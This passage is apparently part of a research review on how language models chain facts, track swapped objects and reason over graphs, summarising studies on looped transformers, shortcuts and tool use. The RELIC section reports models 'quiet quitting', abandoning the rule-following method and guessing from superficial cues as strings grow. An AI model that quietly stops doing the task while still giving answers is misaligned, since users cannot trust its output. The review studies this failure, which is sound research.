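One explanation for failures at two hops is that the model finds the bridge too late. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and earlier research suggests that each fact sits mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the network must first retrieve "Hay" and then look up where Hay was born. If the birthplace is stored in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the network finds Hay only after the signal has passed layer 10.

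Balesni and colleagues cite *Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues, which found that models often identify the bridge but then fail to use it. The paper also found that copying internal states from later layers into earlier ones can improve the answers, as this explanation predicts, because the copied states get another chance to pass through the layer that holds the second fact.

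Late lookup cannot fully explain the failure on invented facts. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been about 50%. It was actually at chance. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts, then only its middle layers on the second facts. The model still failed. They next rewarded it for representing the bridge internally at the right point in the question, which it learned to do for the training families but not for new ones.

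The problem may lie in how the model represents the bridge, the entity that links the two facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as an answer to give, but when it learns where Hay was born, it starts from Hay as a word it has just read. These two representations may differ so much that the network cannot use the first to look up the second fact. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary word.

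### Layers that never practise the second lookup

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more detailed version of this explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 artificial facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. The network learned all the facts. It eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training, even when the first fact had never been part of a two-hop question. If the second fact had not served as a second hop, the network always failed.

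To explain this, the researchers compared what the upper layers do in each case. On a one-hop question, such as where Hay was born, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A simple linear formula could reproduce this conversion almost perfectly. On a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Hay first, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers. If the network has seen a fact only in one-hop questions, its upper layers have not been trained to look that fact up.

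This explanation fits the results with invented facts well. The models should fail on the 243 test families because the second fact had never served as a second hop. With Scala, only the first fact was new, so the model should sometimes succeed if ordinary text had already given it practice at looking up facts about a language from a description of it. The explanation also predicts that models will fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test. It might help explain the low score for years in SOCRATES, if text seldom describes a year and then states a fact about it, but nobody has tested this.

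Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training the upper layers to do lookups from internal representations, helped but required an extra stage of training. The second was a looped transformer, which passes its internal states through the same layers twice. The same layers look up both the first fact and the second, so their training covers every fact. When neither fact had been part of a two-hop question in training, accuracy rose from near chance to 84% with one architecture and 54% with another. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, the looped versions scored 66% and 62%.

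Looping alone does not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a similar looped network, which never correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge had not served as a bridge in training. They attribute the difference to their training data, which had two or four two-hop sentences for each fact, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' data. With few examples, the bridge may stay in a form that the second pass cannot use.

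Zhang and Chen therefore designed networks that convert the bridge back into the form of an input word between the two passes, much as writing it down would. They trained these networks to predict only the final answer, as most experiments of this kind do, and two of the three designs answered almost every such question.

Language models, however, learn to predict every token, which made the task much harder. After "the mother of Anna's", the next token might be "birthplace" or "employer". Next-token prediction trains the network to guess that word at the point where it should be working out who Anna's mother is. One of the two successful designs failed completely under this training. When the researchers removed that one prediction from the training objective, the design learned to answer most of the questions in all four runs, although its accuracy later fell.

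The other successful design averaged a peak of 78% under ordinary next-token training but then declined. It still recalled both facts during the decline, so it was failing to use the bridge for the second lookup. Zhang and Chen split the training signal into three parts and removed the two that depend on which sentences the training set happens to contain. This raised the average peak to 93%, but performance still declined afterward. Researchers who test such a network only at the end of training could miss an ability it had earlier.

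These networks have a few million parameters, so the results may not carry over to commercial models. Subramani describes GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping explains its jump in performance, because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. The small-network experiments make Subramani's explanation plausible, but comparing two commercial models cannot confirm it, because they probably differ in many other ways.

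### Answers that appear before the bridge

The explanations so far assume that a model works through the hops in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on real questions with two to four hops. To find out when each intermediate answer becomes available, they copied an internal state into a separate description prompt and checked what the model described.

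On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared in earlier layers than the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge was readable only from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages do not show this inversion on four-hop questions, but they cover only the 42 questions it answered correctly.

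Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. To test whether these early guesses affect the final answer, they disrupted the early internal states at the end of the question. This strongly affected GPT-J's answers but had much less effect on those of Llama 3, the stronger model, which seems to depend less on early guesses.

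A direct link would also make the answer appear before the bridge, and the scores fit this explanation. Llama 3 correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions whose separate facts it knew, and 41% of both the three-hop and the four-hop ones. If it worked hop by hop, its accuracy should have dropped with the fourth hop, unless the four-hop questions happened to be easier. GPT-4, a much stronger model, got less than 10% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. Many of Llama 3's correct answers may therefore have come from shortcuts, in which case the reversed order is better evidence about shortcuts than about how models chain facts. Repeating the experiment on SOCRATES would help settle this.

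### An ability that appears late in training

Chaining can be difficult even when the model does not have to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, almost all on a trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gives the birth years of Ann and two other people, then matches each of three more people to someone born in the same year. For example, if Bob is matched to Ann, the model must then say when Bob was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

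When the prompt stated the birth year directly, every model was at least 99.1% accurate. On the two-hop version, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat guessing, with about 50% accuracy. A model would get the same score by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

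The facts were in the prompt, so their location in the network cannot explain this failure. Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary text teaches latent two-hop reasoning slowly, and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training rather than at the end. Yang and colleagues also found that the ability emerges during training on ordinary text.

Larger models trained on more data do far better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop, so it only had to match entries. When he repeated the tables and the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, without writing intermediate steps.

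## Keeping track of objects that are moved

State tracking, like chaining facts, takes a series of dependent steps. But there can be hundreds of them, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. In a common test, someone repeatedly swaps objects among five positions, and the model has to say where each object ends up.

Suppose positions 1 to 5 hold objects A to E, and someone makes four swaps. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after each swap.

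| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 1 and 5 | E C D A B |

Each row depends on the row above it, so 1,000 swaps require 1,000 steps in sequence. A transformer that answers immediately has far fewer than 1,000 layers.

### Combining neighbouring swaps

A faster method gives the same answer. Together, the first two swaps move the object in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 3 to 2. The last two exchange the objects in positions 3 and 4 and those in positions 1 and 5. A solver can work out both combined moves at the same time, because neither depends on where the objects are, and then join them. Object A goes from position 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 4, as in the table, and tracing the other objects gives E C D A B.

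This takes two rounds instead of four steps. Each round halves the number of moves left to combine, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds. Computer scientists call this tree-like method an associative scan. It works because grouping the moves differently doesn't change the result, as long as they stay in order.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can use this method for any system with a finite number of states, such as the 120 arrangements of five objects. Doubling the sequence length adds only a fixed number of layers. They define a shortcut as any network whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps, so their term covers this exact method too.

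Some systems need even fewer layers. A single layer can track a light switch by counting the flips, and two layers can track an object that moves left and right along a row with a wall at each end. Liu and colleagues worked out which systems allow this using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows how to split a system into simple parts, much as a whole number splits into primes. If every part is either a counter that wraps round, like a clock, or a memory cell that new values overwrite, a fixed number of layers is enough for a sequence of any length.

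However, the counting methods require the network to turn a count such as 57 into "odd". A standard transformer has no built-in operation for that, so it has to store the answer for each count, and these methods are exact only up to the largest count it has stored.

A trained network may learn whether a number of flips is odd or even only for the numbers common in its training data. When each of 100 inputs is equally likely to flip the switch or leave it alone, more than 99% of random sequences have between 35 and 65 flips. A network trained on them can learn that 57 is odd without learning that 90 is even. Liu and colleagues' transformers lost accuracy when flips were more or less common than in training, and this failure to learn uncommon numbers of flips also helps explain why they failed on longer sequences.

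Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 systems, including rearrangements of five objects. For each system, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate within the training range. LSTMs, an older kind of network that updates its state one input at a time, were still perfectly accurate on the unusual and longer sequences. So were transformers that wrote out each state and gave more weight to recent tokens.

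### Why five objects are harder than four

Rearrangements of up to four objects break down into counters and memory cells. For example, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that with three objects, a solver only needs to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and count rotations in threes. Rearrangements of five objects do not break down this way, and a complexity argument suggests that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track them over sequences of every length.

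The argument combines two proved results with a conjecture. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer that stores numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can compute. In 1986 Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuits to get slowly deeper as the input grows. If such a transformer could track five objects through any number of moves, the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Lee still described this as a conjecture in November 2026, in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*.

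The argument applies only to a single forward pass and sequences of unlimited length, so it leaves some real failures unexplained. The tree-like method needs only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, which a network with a few dozen layers might manage. A model that writes out enough steps is not subject to the limit. If a model loses track after two swaps, or after writing out its reasoning, the cause must be something else.

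### Two methods that models learn

Li and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models (Pythia is a family of open research models) to give the arrangement of objects after every move, then looked inside the models to see which method they used. For training, they generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects and another million for five objects. The models learned one of two methods, neither of which updated the arrangement one move at a time across the layers.

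Some models used the tree-like method. To test for it, the researchers changed the first move in a sequence, then patched in the original internal states up to a chosen position. The length they had to patch to restore the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if each layer combines about twice as many moves as the one before.

Other models first calculated parity, which is whether an arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach. They did this in their early layers, partly by attending to the moves that change parity. In the worked example parity is even, which rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements. The models then used a tree-like process to choose among the remaining arrangements. A probe could detect parity in the early layers of these models, but in the purely tree-like models it could detect parity only at the last layer or not at all.

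Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Models that used parity generally failed at shorter lengths, but they still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right. Calculating parity takes little computation and never rules out the correct answer. The models were less reliable at choosing among the arrangements that remained.

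An efficient method therefore differs from a brittle shortcut, although both can use few layers. The tree-like method is exact for any sequence if the network has enough layers and has learned to combine every pair of moves correctly. A model that used only parity and guessed the rest would be right once in 60 attempts on average. The models Li and colleagues trained were between these extremes, because they used efficient methods but had learned them imperfectly.

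Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the method. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually learned the tree-like method, while untrained ones usually learned the parity method. The pretrained models also learned the parity method if they were first trained to predict parity. These were small models trained for a single task, so it is unclear whether large models use either method when they process ordinary text.

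### Documents with a thousand swaps

Some newer models do not seem to combine moves at all when they answer immediately. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B sequences of five-object rearrangements. Without written steps, it got 3 of 100 two-move sequences right and typically repeated the latest move as if that were the final arrangement, a shortcut that works only when there has been one move. This would also explain why a much smaller Qwen model got 296 of 299 sequences right after one move and 2 of 299 after two. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its steps, it solved 96 of the 100 two-move sequences and every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 moves.

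Lee also wrote documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times and asked ten models where everyone ended up. The models could reason at length but not run code. Lee wrote only five documents of each length, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | 1,000-swap documents solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
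| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0 |

The best results are impressive because a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. To get 1,000 swaps right half the time, a solver whose errors are independent can make an error on at most about 0.07% of swaps. Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, or close to 30 tokens per swap at every length, as we would expect if it updated the rooms step by step.

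The scores of zero have different causes. Nemotron hit its output limit on every document without giving an answer. Terra, Luna and Qwen placed between 0.6 and 1.2 people correctly on average. A random arrangement would on average place one person correctly, so these models had completely lost track of the state.

The models could still read the swaps. Lee asked them to list the pair swapped in each line, 50 lines at a time, and had a simple program apply the swaps in order. Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron then solved every document. This suggests that combining the swaps was the hard part, although splitting the document into short pieces also made it easier for the models to keep their place.

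### State tracking in code

In a similar test with programs, the main problem was losing one's place. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied a model trained to predict what a Python program will do by writing each command as it runs, followed by the new value of every variable. The test programs rearranged the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times. Both this model and GPT-5 did worse on longer programs.

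The code model rarely updated the variables incorrectly. Instead, it wrote down the wrong next command and then carried it out correctly. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model got 90% of the programs right at 128 steps, a length at which it had failed without this help. These errors are copying slips in a sound procedure, so they are not evidence of a shortcut. Rahmani did not run the same check on GPT-5.

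Accuracy also depended on the type of data. When the code model applied five functions in a row, it got every test right on data such as numbers, lists or sets, but only 25% right on strings of text. Rahmani blames the tokeniser, which can split the same characters differently depending on what surrounds them.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) tests models at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables keep one value. At the second, commands overwrite them with new values. At the third, a command can change a variable using its own value, as in x = x + 5, and at the hardest, it can swap two variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000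 and 64,000 tokens.

Output limits may account for some of this. When Lee reran part of the test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 long problems at the third level and hit the limit on the other 13. The limit seems to explain fewer of GPT-6 Sol's failures. Sol solved one of the 30 and ran out of tokens on only two. With four times the limit and more reasoning effort, it still solved only four. Transformers can in theory solve problems at this level with a fixed number of layers, so the five-object argument cannot explain Sol's result. When Sol could run code, it solved 25 of the 30.

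### When models stop trying the full method

A model may also know a suitable method but abandon it as the problem grows. Petty, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RELIC* with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. If the rules are "S becomes A B", "A becomes x" and "B becomes y", then xy is valid and yx is not. The models had to decide whether a string was valid under grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols.

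In this task, the solver has to track every way the rules could have produced each part of the string, which requires more than following a list of moves. Standard algorithms do about eight times as much work when the string doubles in length. The researchers tested eight models in April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy where guessing would score 50%, but every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

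On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models often searched for a way to build the string from the rules. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from superficial features, such as length. One model rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the models' written reasoning, and the share that followed the rules peaked at short string lengths and then fell quickly. They measured this shift against string length, so the evidence that larger grammars also cause it is less direct.

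The amount of reasoning followed a similar curve, peaking at around a tenth of the token limit and then declining, when it should have risen steeply with length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and conclude that o3 and o4-mini must have started guessing too, although OpenAI hides those models' full reasoning. The token counts for o3 and o4-mini are weaker evidence than the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models, because some long strings could be correctly rejected with little reasoning. The invalid strings were random, and a long random string is more likely to contain two neighbouring symbols that the grammar never allows together.

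These models are now old, and Sonnet 5.5's reasoning on the room swaps grew in proportion to the number of swaps. But that task lists every move in order, whereas checking a string requires a search. Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi also require long sequences of moves, which the solver has to choose.

### Recurrence as a remedy

A recurrent network applies the same update repeatedly, so its computation can grow with the problem. In experiments by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, small networks with a running memory learned the three easier levels from sequences of up to 256 assignments and still solved them at 64,000 assignments. The best of these networks began to fail on swaps at about ten times the training length. Ordinary transformers of the same size did not fully learn swaps even at training lengths.

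Researchers can also add recurrence to an existing transformer by looping some of its layers. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small Qwen model and trained it on at most 32 swaps, with one loop per swap. After each loop, the model had to predict the arrangement at that point. It got 95.5% of 512-swap sequences right on average. When trained instead to write out each arrangement, the same model scored 0.8%, which is what guessing among 120 arrangements would give. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' transformers generalised when they wrote out each state, possibly because their attention favoured recent tokens.

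Besides looping the model, Wang and colleagues had to stop its internal states from growing or shrinking over many loops. Without that correction, a version trained on 16 moves worked only on sequences up to about twice that length, instead of 16 times. When they rewarded only the final answer, it reached at most eight times its training length. Supplying the intermediate arrangements teaches the model one reusable step, much as Wei's training did for multiplication. It also commits the model to the slow method, which takes 512 loops for 512 swaps, while the tree-like method would take nine rounds.

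Intermediate arrangements are easy to generate for artificial swaps but rarely available for real tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore tried using the model's own answers to shorter versions of each problem as training targets. After training on up to 16 moves, this version was 85% accurate at identifying the contents of a given box after 256 moves. The main method was less consistent on larger models. With a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the same test averaged 80.7% over three training runs, although the best run reached 100%.

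Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained looped networks on sequences of two to ten swaps and rewarded only the final arrangement. On sequences with 20 to 40 swaps, their best network solved 35.1% and ordinary transformers solved none. On 40 to 80 swaps, their best network was near chance. A one-layer looped network solved 90.6% of sequences with 11 to 19 swaps when each swap was a single token, but at most 0.3% when the input described the swaps in short sentences.

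## Graphs described in text

The prompts for path-star graphs described each graph as an edge list, which lists the links between nodes, called edges, one by one. For example, the list (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 5) describes a graph in two pieces, with nodes 1, 2 and 3 in one piece and nodes 4 and 5 in the other. Nodes 1 and 3 are connected by a route through node 2.

The lists (5, 4), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (C, A), (E, B), (A, D) describe the same undirected graph, with nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 renamed C, A, D, E and B. The order and the names are arbitrary, but changing them often changes a language model's answer.

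### Order, names and format

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, tested six open models on 49 kinds of graph problem and varied node names, link order and format separately. A drop in accuracy after renaming the nodes is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop after shuffling the links, because renaming leaves the amount of work the same. Shuffling can add work. A sorted list keeps most of a node's links together, but in a shuffled list the solver has to search the whole list for each node's neighbours.

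G1, a version of the Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on graph problems, became less accurate on one task when researchers renumbered the nodes at random. In this task, the nodes form two groups, with links only between the groups, and the model has to pair off as many linked nodes as possible. In the original problems, the nodes in each group were always numbered consecutively, for example 1 to 6 and 7 to 12, so G1 could identify the groups from the numbers.

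The order in which the links were listed also affected accuracy. When the larger G1 model counted the separate pieces of a graph, it was right 87.0% of the time with sorted links and 61.0% with shuffled ones. An earlier study of six models, *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), also found that random orders led to lower accuracy than orders that follow a depth-first search or a breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from the start.

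Larger models are more robust to changes in format. gpt-oss-120B scored 88% in three of Herbst and colleagues' four formats. It did worse only in the one that puts the starts and ends of the links in two separate lists, so the solver has to match them by position. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four other formats, including a table with a row and a column for every node. On graphs with few links, accuracy at deciding whether two nodes are connected ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. Over all 24 types of problem, the gap between a model's best and worst format was 9.2 points for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, 2.8 for o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. The models tested in *GTA* all date from early 2025 or before.

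### How often a node is mentioned

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test whether models follow the links at all. Its benchmark, NLGraph, has 29,370 problems in eight tasks, ranging from checking whether two nodes are connected to finding the largest possible flow through a network. They mainly tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is long out of date.

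They suspected that the model judged whether two nodes were connected by counting how often the prompt mentioned them. A node with many links appears many times in an edge list and is also more likely to be connected to any other node. To test this, they wrote two sets of 120 problems in which relying on these counts gives the wrong answer. In the first, the graph consists of separate chains and the question is about the two ends of one chain, which are connected but appear only once each. In the second, the graph consists of dense clusters and the question is about nodes in different clusters, which appear often but are not connected.

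| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Dense clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| With solved examples | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| With examples that show the reasoning | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| The same, with a vote over five attempts | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% |
| "Think step by step", no examples | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Average | 78.4% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 23.6 percentage points on chains and 7.4 on clusters. Wang and colleagues describe a drop of more than 40% across various settings, but only one of the ten comparisons shows a drop of more than 40 points.

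The results only partly support the explanation that the model counts mentions. The two ends of a chain are as far apart as possible, so a model that follows links but loses track of long routes would also wrongly answer "not connected". With examples that showed the reasoning, the model did almost as well on clusters as on ordinary graphs, although counting mentions should have misled it on clusters. The step-by-step prompt produced the opposite pattern, with very high accuracy on chains, where the answer is always "yes", and near-chance accuracy on clusters, where it is always "no", which looks more like a tendency to say "yes". The best evidence for counting mentions comes from the first two prompts, where accuracy fell on both chains and clusters.

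### Counting the links into an answer

A better test changes the cue and keeps the route and the right answer the same. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, did this with ProsQA-Ext, a graph-search dataset. Each problem is a list of statements such as "A is B", which act as one-way links, followed by a question about which of two candidates a starting node leads to. They trained five versions of a small four-layer transformer on 400,000 problems of three to six hops, varying what the model did between reading the problem and answering.

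| Version | Before answering | Cue that strongly affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Links into the candidates |
| Pause tokens | Processes six meaningless tokens | Links into the candidates |
| Chain of thought | Writes out the shortest route | Links into and out of the possible first steps |
| Latent reasoning (two versions) | Feeds its internal state back in as input, for six steps | Neither |

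Cheng and Zhang say they designed the dataset to have no superficial cues. But they also report that their method of generating graphs, inherited from an older dataset, tended to give the correct candidate fewer incoming links than the wrong one.

To find out which versions used this cue, the researchers made matched pairs of problems. Suppose the route R → A → B → C leads from the start, R, to the correct candidate, C, and a separate chain, S → T → D, leads to the wrong candidate, D. A spare link starts at a node E, which cannot be reached from R, and the researchers can point this link at either candidate.

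| Spare link | Links into C (correct) | Links into D (wrong) | Candidate with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → D | 1 | 2 | C |
| E → C | 2 | 1 | D |

A model that follows the links from R will answer C both times, while one that picks the candidate with fewer incoming links will be right only the first time. Moving the spare link greatly changed the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions on both short and long problems. It had much less effect on the latent versions and hardly any on the chain-of-thought version.

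The chain-of-thought version relied on a similar cue earlier in the problem. Its first written step has to name the node after R, and in the training data the right choice tended to have fewer incoming links and more outgoing links than the alternatives. Cheng and Zhang therefore made a second set of pairs by moving spare links from one of R's two possible next nodes to the other. Moving the links strongly affected the chain-of-thought version's first step and final answer, but had little effect on the other four versions.

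The chain-of-thought version's training probably explains this. The model learned to write only the shortest route, with no dead ends, so it had to choose the first step before writing anything that could help, as in the path-star task. A model that learns to write out a whole search would rely less on the cue. The result is therefore a reason for caution about training on finished solutions, not evidence against written reasoning in general.

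On problems of seven to twelve hops, the latent versions did best and the chain-of-thought version did worst. However, a different program generated these longer problems, and it gave both candidates exactly one incoming link. This removed the cue that the direct and pause-token versions had been using, so length alone may not explain why they got worse.

### Looking for a search inside the network

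The latent versions ignore these two cues but may not be searching the graph, so Cheng and Zhang also patched internal states between pairs of eight-hop problems, one step at a time. In each pair, swapping the ends of two links made the other candidate correct. If the network searches outwards from the start, a change near the start should affect its early states, and a change further away should affect only later ones.

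This pattern was clear in the latent version that had to answer from its six internal states alone, without looking back at the prompt. It was weaker in the other latent version and absent in the pause-token version. The first version seems to cover more than one hop per step, since it did equally well with five, six or seven steps. These are tiny networks trained on a single puzzle, so the results don't show whether commercial models count links or search.

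Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, looked for evidence of a search algorithm in a larger model trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a graph to navigate and inferred the sequences of nodes that its successive layers might be processing. These sequences did not support breadth-first or depth-first search. Instead, the model's attention shifted gradually towards the correct path as it processed the prompt, and its representation of the goal slowly separated from that of the competing node.

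They conclude that the model probably does not search step by step or use an accurate map of the graph. The finding against the two standard searches does not rule out other exact methods. The model could trace the route backwards from the goal, as small networks seemed to do on star graphs, or join neighbouring links in parallel, as some networks do with swaps. Attention that moves towards the correct path would fit either method.

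### Brain scans with named regions

Unlike the names in these puzzles, names in real graphs often mean something, and a model might answer from what it knows about them. Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, tested this by asking six models to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the brain scans of 768 people, 280 of whom had it. Each person's graph had 116 brain regions and 667 links, joining the pairs of regions whose activity rose and fell together most strongly. A model that sees the name of a frontal region might recall that ADHD affects frontal regions and ignore the links.

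They ran five probes:

| What they varied or checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt showed regions as numbers, as numbers with a key, or as names | Accuracy changed by up to 12 points, in no consistent direction |
| Whether link strengths were raw correlations or scores relative to the whole group | With relative scores, every model diagnosed ADHD more often and was less accurate overall |
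| Whether models could find the 20 most connected regions and the 10 most connected pairs of brain networks | GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded for 77.2% and 97.8% of people, most other models for far fewer |
| Whether replacing some of the most connected regions mattered more when the change targeted networks linked to ADHD | It made a significant difference in 5 of 36 comparisons |
| Whether the models' explanations matched the data, for ten people per model | The models read the same evidence in contradictory ways |

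Adding a key with the region names raised the share of ADHD cases that Qwen3 caught from 44% to 80%, but lowered it from 51% to 46% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so the models did not consistently use the names instead of the connections. If the names had prompted the models to recall the same medical facts, the diagnoses should have shifted in a similar direction. The format of the numbers had a more consistent effect. Switching from correlations to relative scores moved Llama from mostly answering "healthy" to almost always answering "ADHD". The share of ADHD cases it caught rose from 19% to 93%, while the share of healthy people it identified correctly fell from 83% to 5%.

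The poor diagnoses are weaker evidence of a shortcut. Answering "healthy" for everyone would be right 63.5% of the time, and no model did meaningfully better. But Roy and Saifuddin did not check whether a conventional statistical method could diagnose ADHD from the same links. If the links carry little information about the condition, even a perfect reasoner would do badly. GPT-5.6-Luna could clearly read the graphs, so its near-chance diagnoses may be due to uninformative links rather than a shortcut.

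The explanations suggest that at least some models did not weigh the evidence consistently. Two people each had only one link between regions within a network involved in attention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash misclassified both, describing this feature as part of a "balanced, integrated profile" typical of a healthy person in one case and as a sign of ADHD in the other.

### Walking the graph with a tool

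A model can explore a graph through a tool that shows only the neighbours of the current node, instead of reading the whole graph. In *GraphWalk*, Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) first tested this on ten mazes, each a grid of ten by ten cells with a route of at least 15 steps. With the whole maze in its prompt, GPT-4.1 found a valid route in one of the ten. With a tool that listed the open cells next to its position, it solved all ten. GPT-4.1-mini went from none to ten, while the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, solved none either way. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved all ten without tools.

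The tool also made the task easier by giving each cell's straight-line distance to the goal. A model could move greedily to the open cell nearest the goal and step back from dead ends. This is a reasonable way to solve a small maze, but it means the improvement is not evidence of lookahead.

The second experiment had no such hint. Ghandi and colleagues generated random graphs with meaningless labels and asked 12 types of question about them, such as which nodes have one kind of link but not another. The table gives the share of the 120 answers that were correct.

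| Nodes in the graph | GPT-4.1 with tools | GPT-4.1 without tools | o4-mini without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.2% | 17.5% | 49.2% |
| 150 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| 200 | 28.3% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 500 | 26.7% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

Tools kept GPT-4.1's accuracy nearly constant as the graphs grew, but it was low throughout. Ghandi and colleagues did not give tools to the reasoning models, so it is unclear how much tools would have helped the strongest model.

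On the 100-node graphs, no model with tools ever counted nodes or links correctly, and no model, with or without tools, found all the paths when their length could vary. The tools may partly explain the counting failures, since none of them counts anything and a model has to collect the nodes over many calls. Models also got stuck in loops, or found the right evidence but gave the answer in the wrong format, which the grader marked as wrong.

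### Writing a program instead

A model that writes code can have a program do the search. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) compared writing code with using a graph-walking tool to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in 50-node graphs. With the tool, the model made no errors on paths of one or two links but became unreliable on longer ones. At four links, its mean squared error was 2.46, so it was typically off by one or two links. When it wrote and ran a program, it made no errors at any length, because a breadth-first search takes only a few lines of code.

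When a model solves a problem by writing code, the difficulty shifts to understanding the question. In tests reported in *GraphSkill* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), every program that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote ran without crashing, and its only failures were wrong answers. Such errors are easy to miss, like the mistranslated logic grids that still had exactly one solution.

GraphSkill tries to catch errors in a model's program by having the model solve the problem in words on very small graphs and then checking the program against those answers. This works because models are much more reliable on small graphs. On single-step problems, all three models tested were always right on graphs with fewer than ten nodes, but were right only 16% to 57% of the time on graphs with more than 200. On problems that combine several algorithms, GraphSkill raised a small Qwen model's accuracy to 73.3%, compared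 with 56.7% for an earlier code-writing system. However, if the model misunderstands the question, its answers for the small graphs may contain the same mistake as its program, and the check would miss it.

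## Puzzles of growing size

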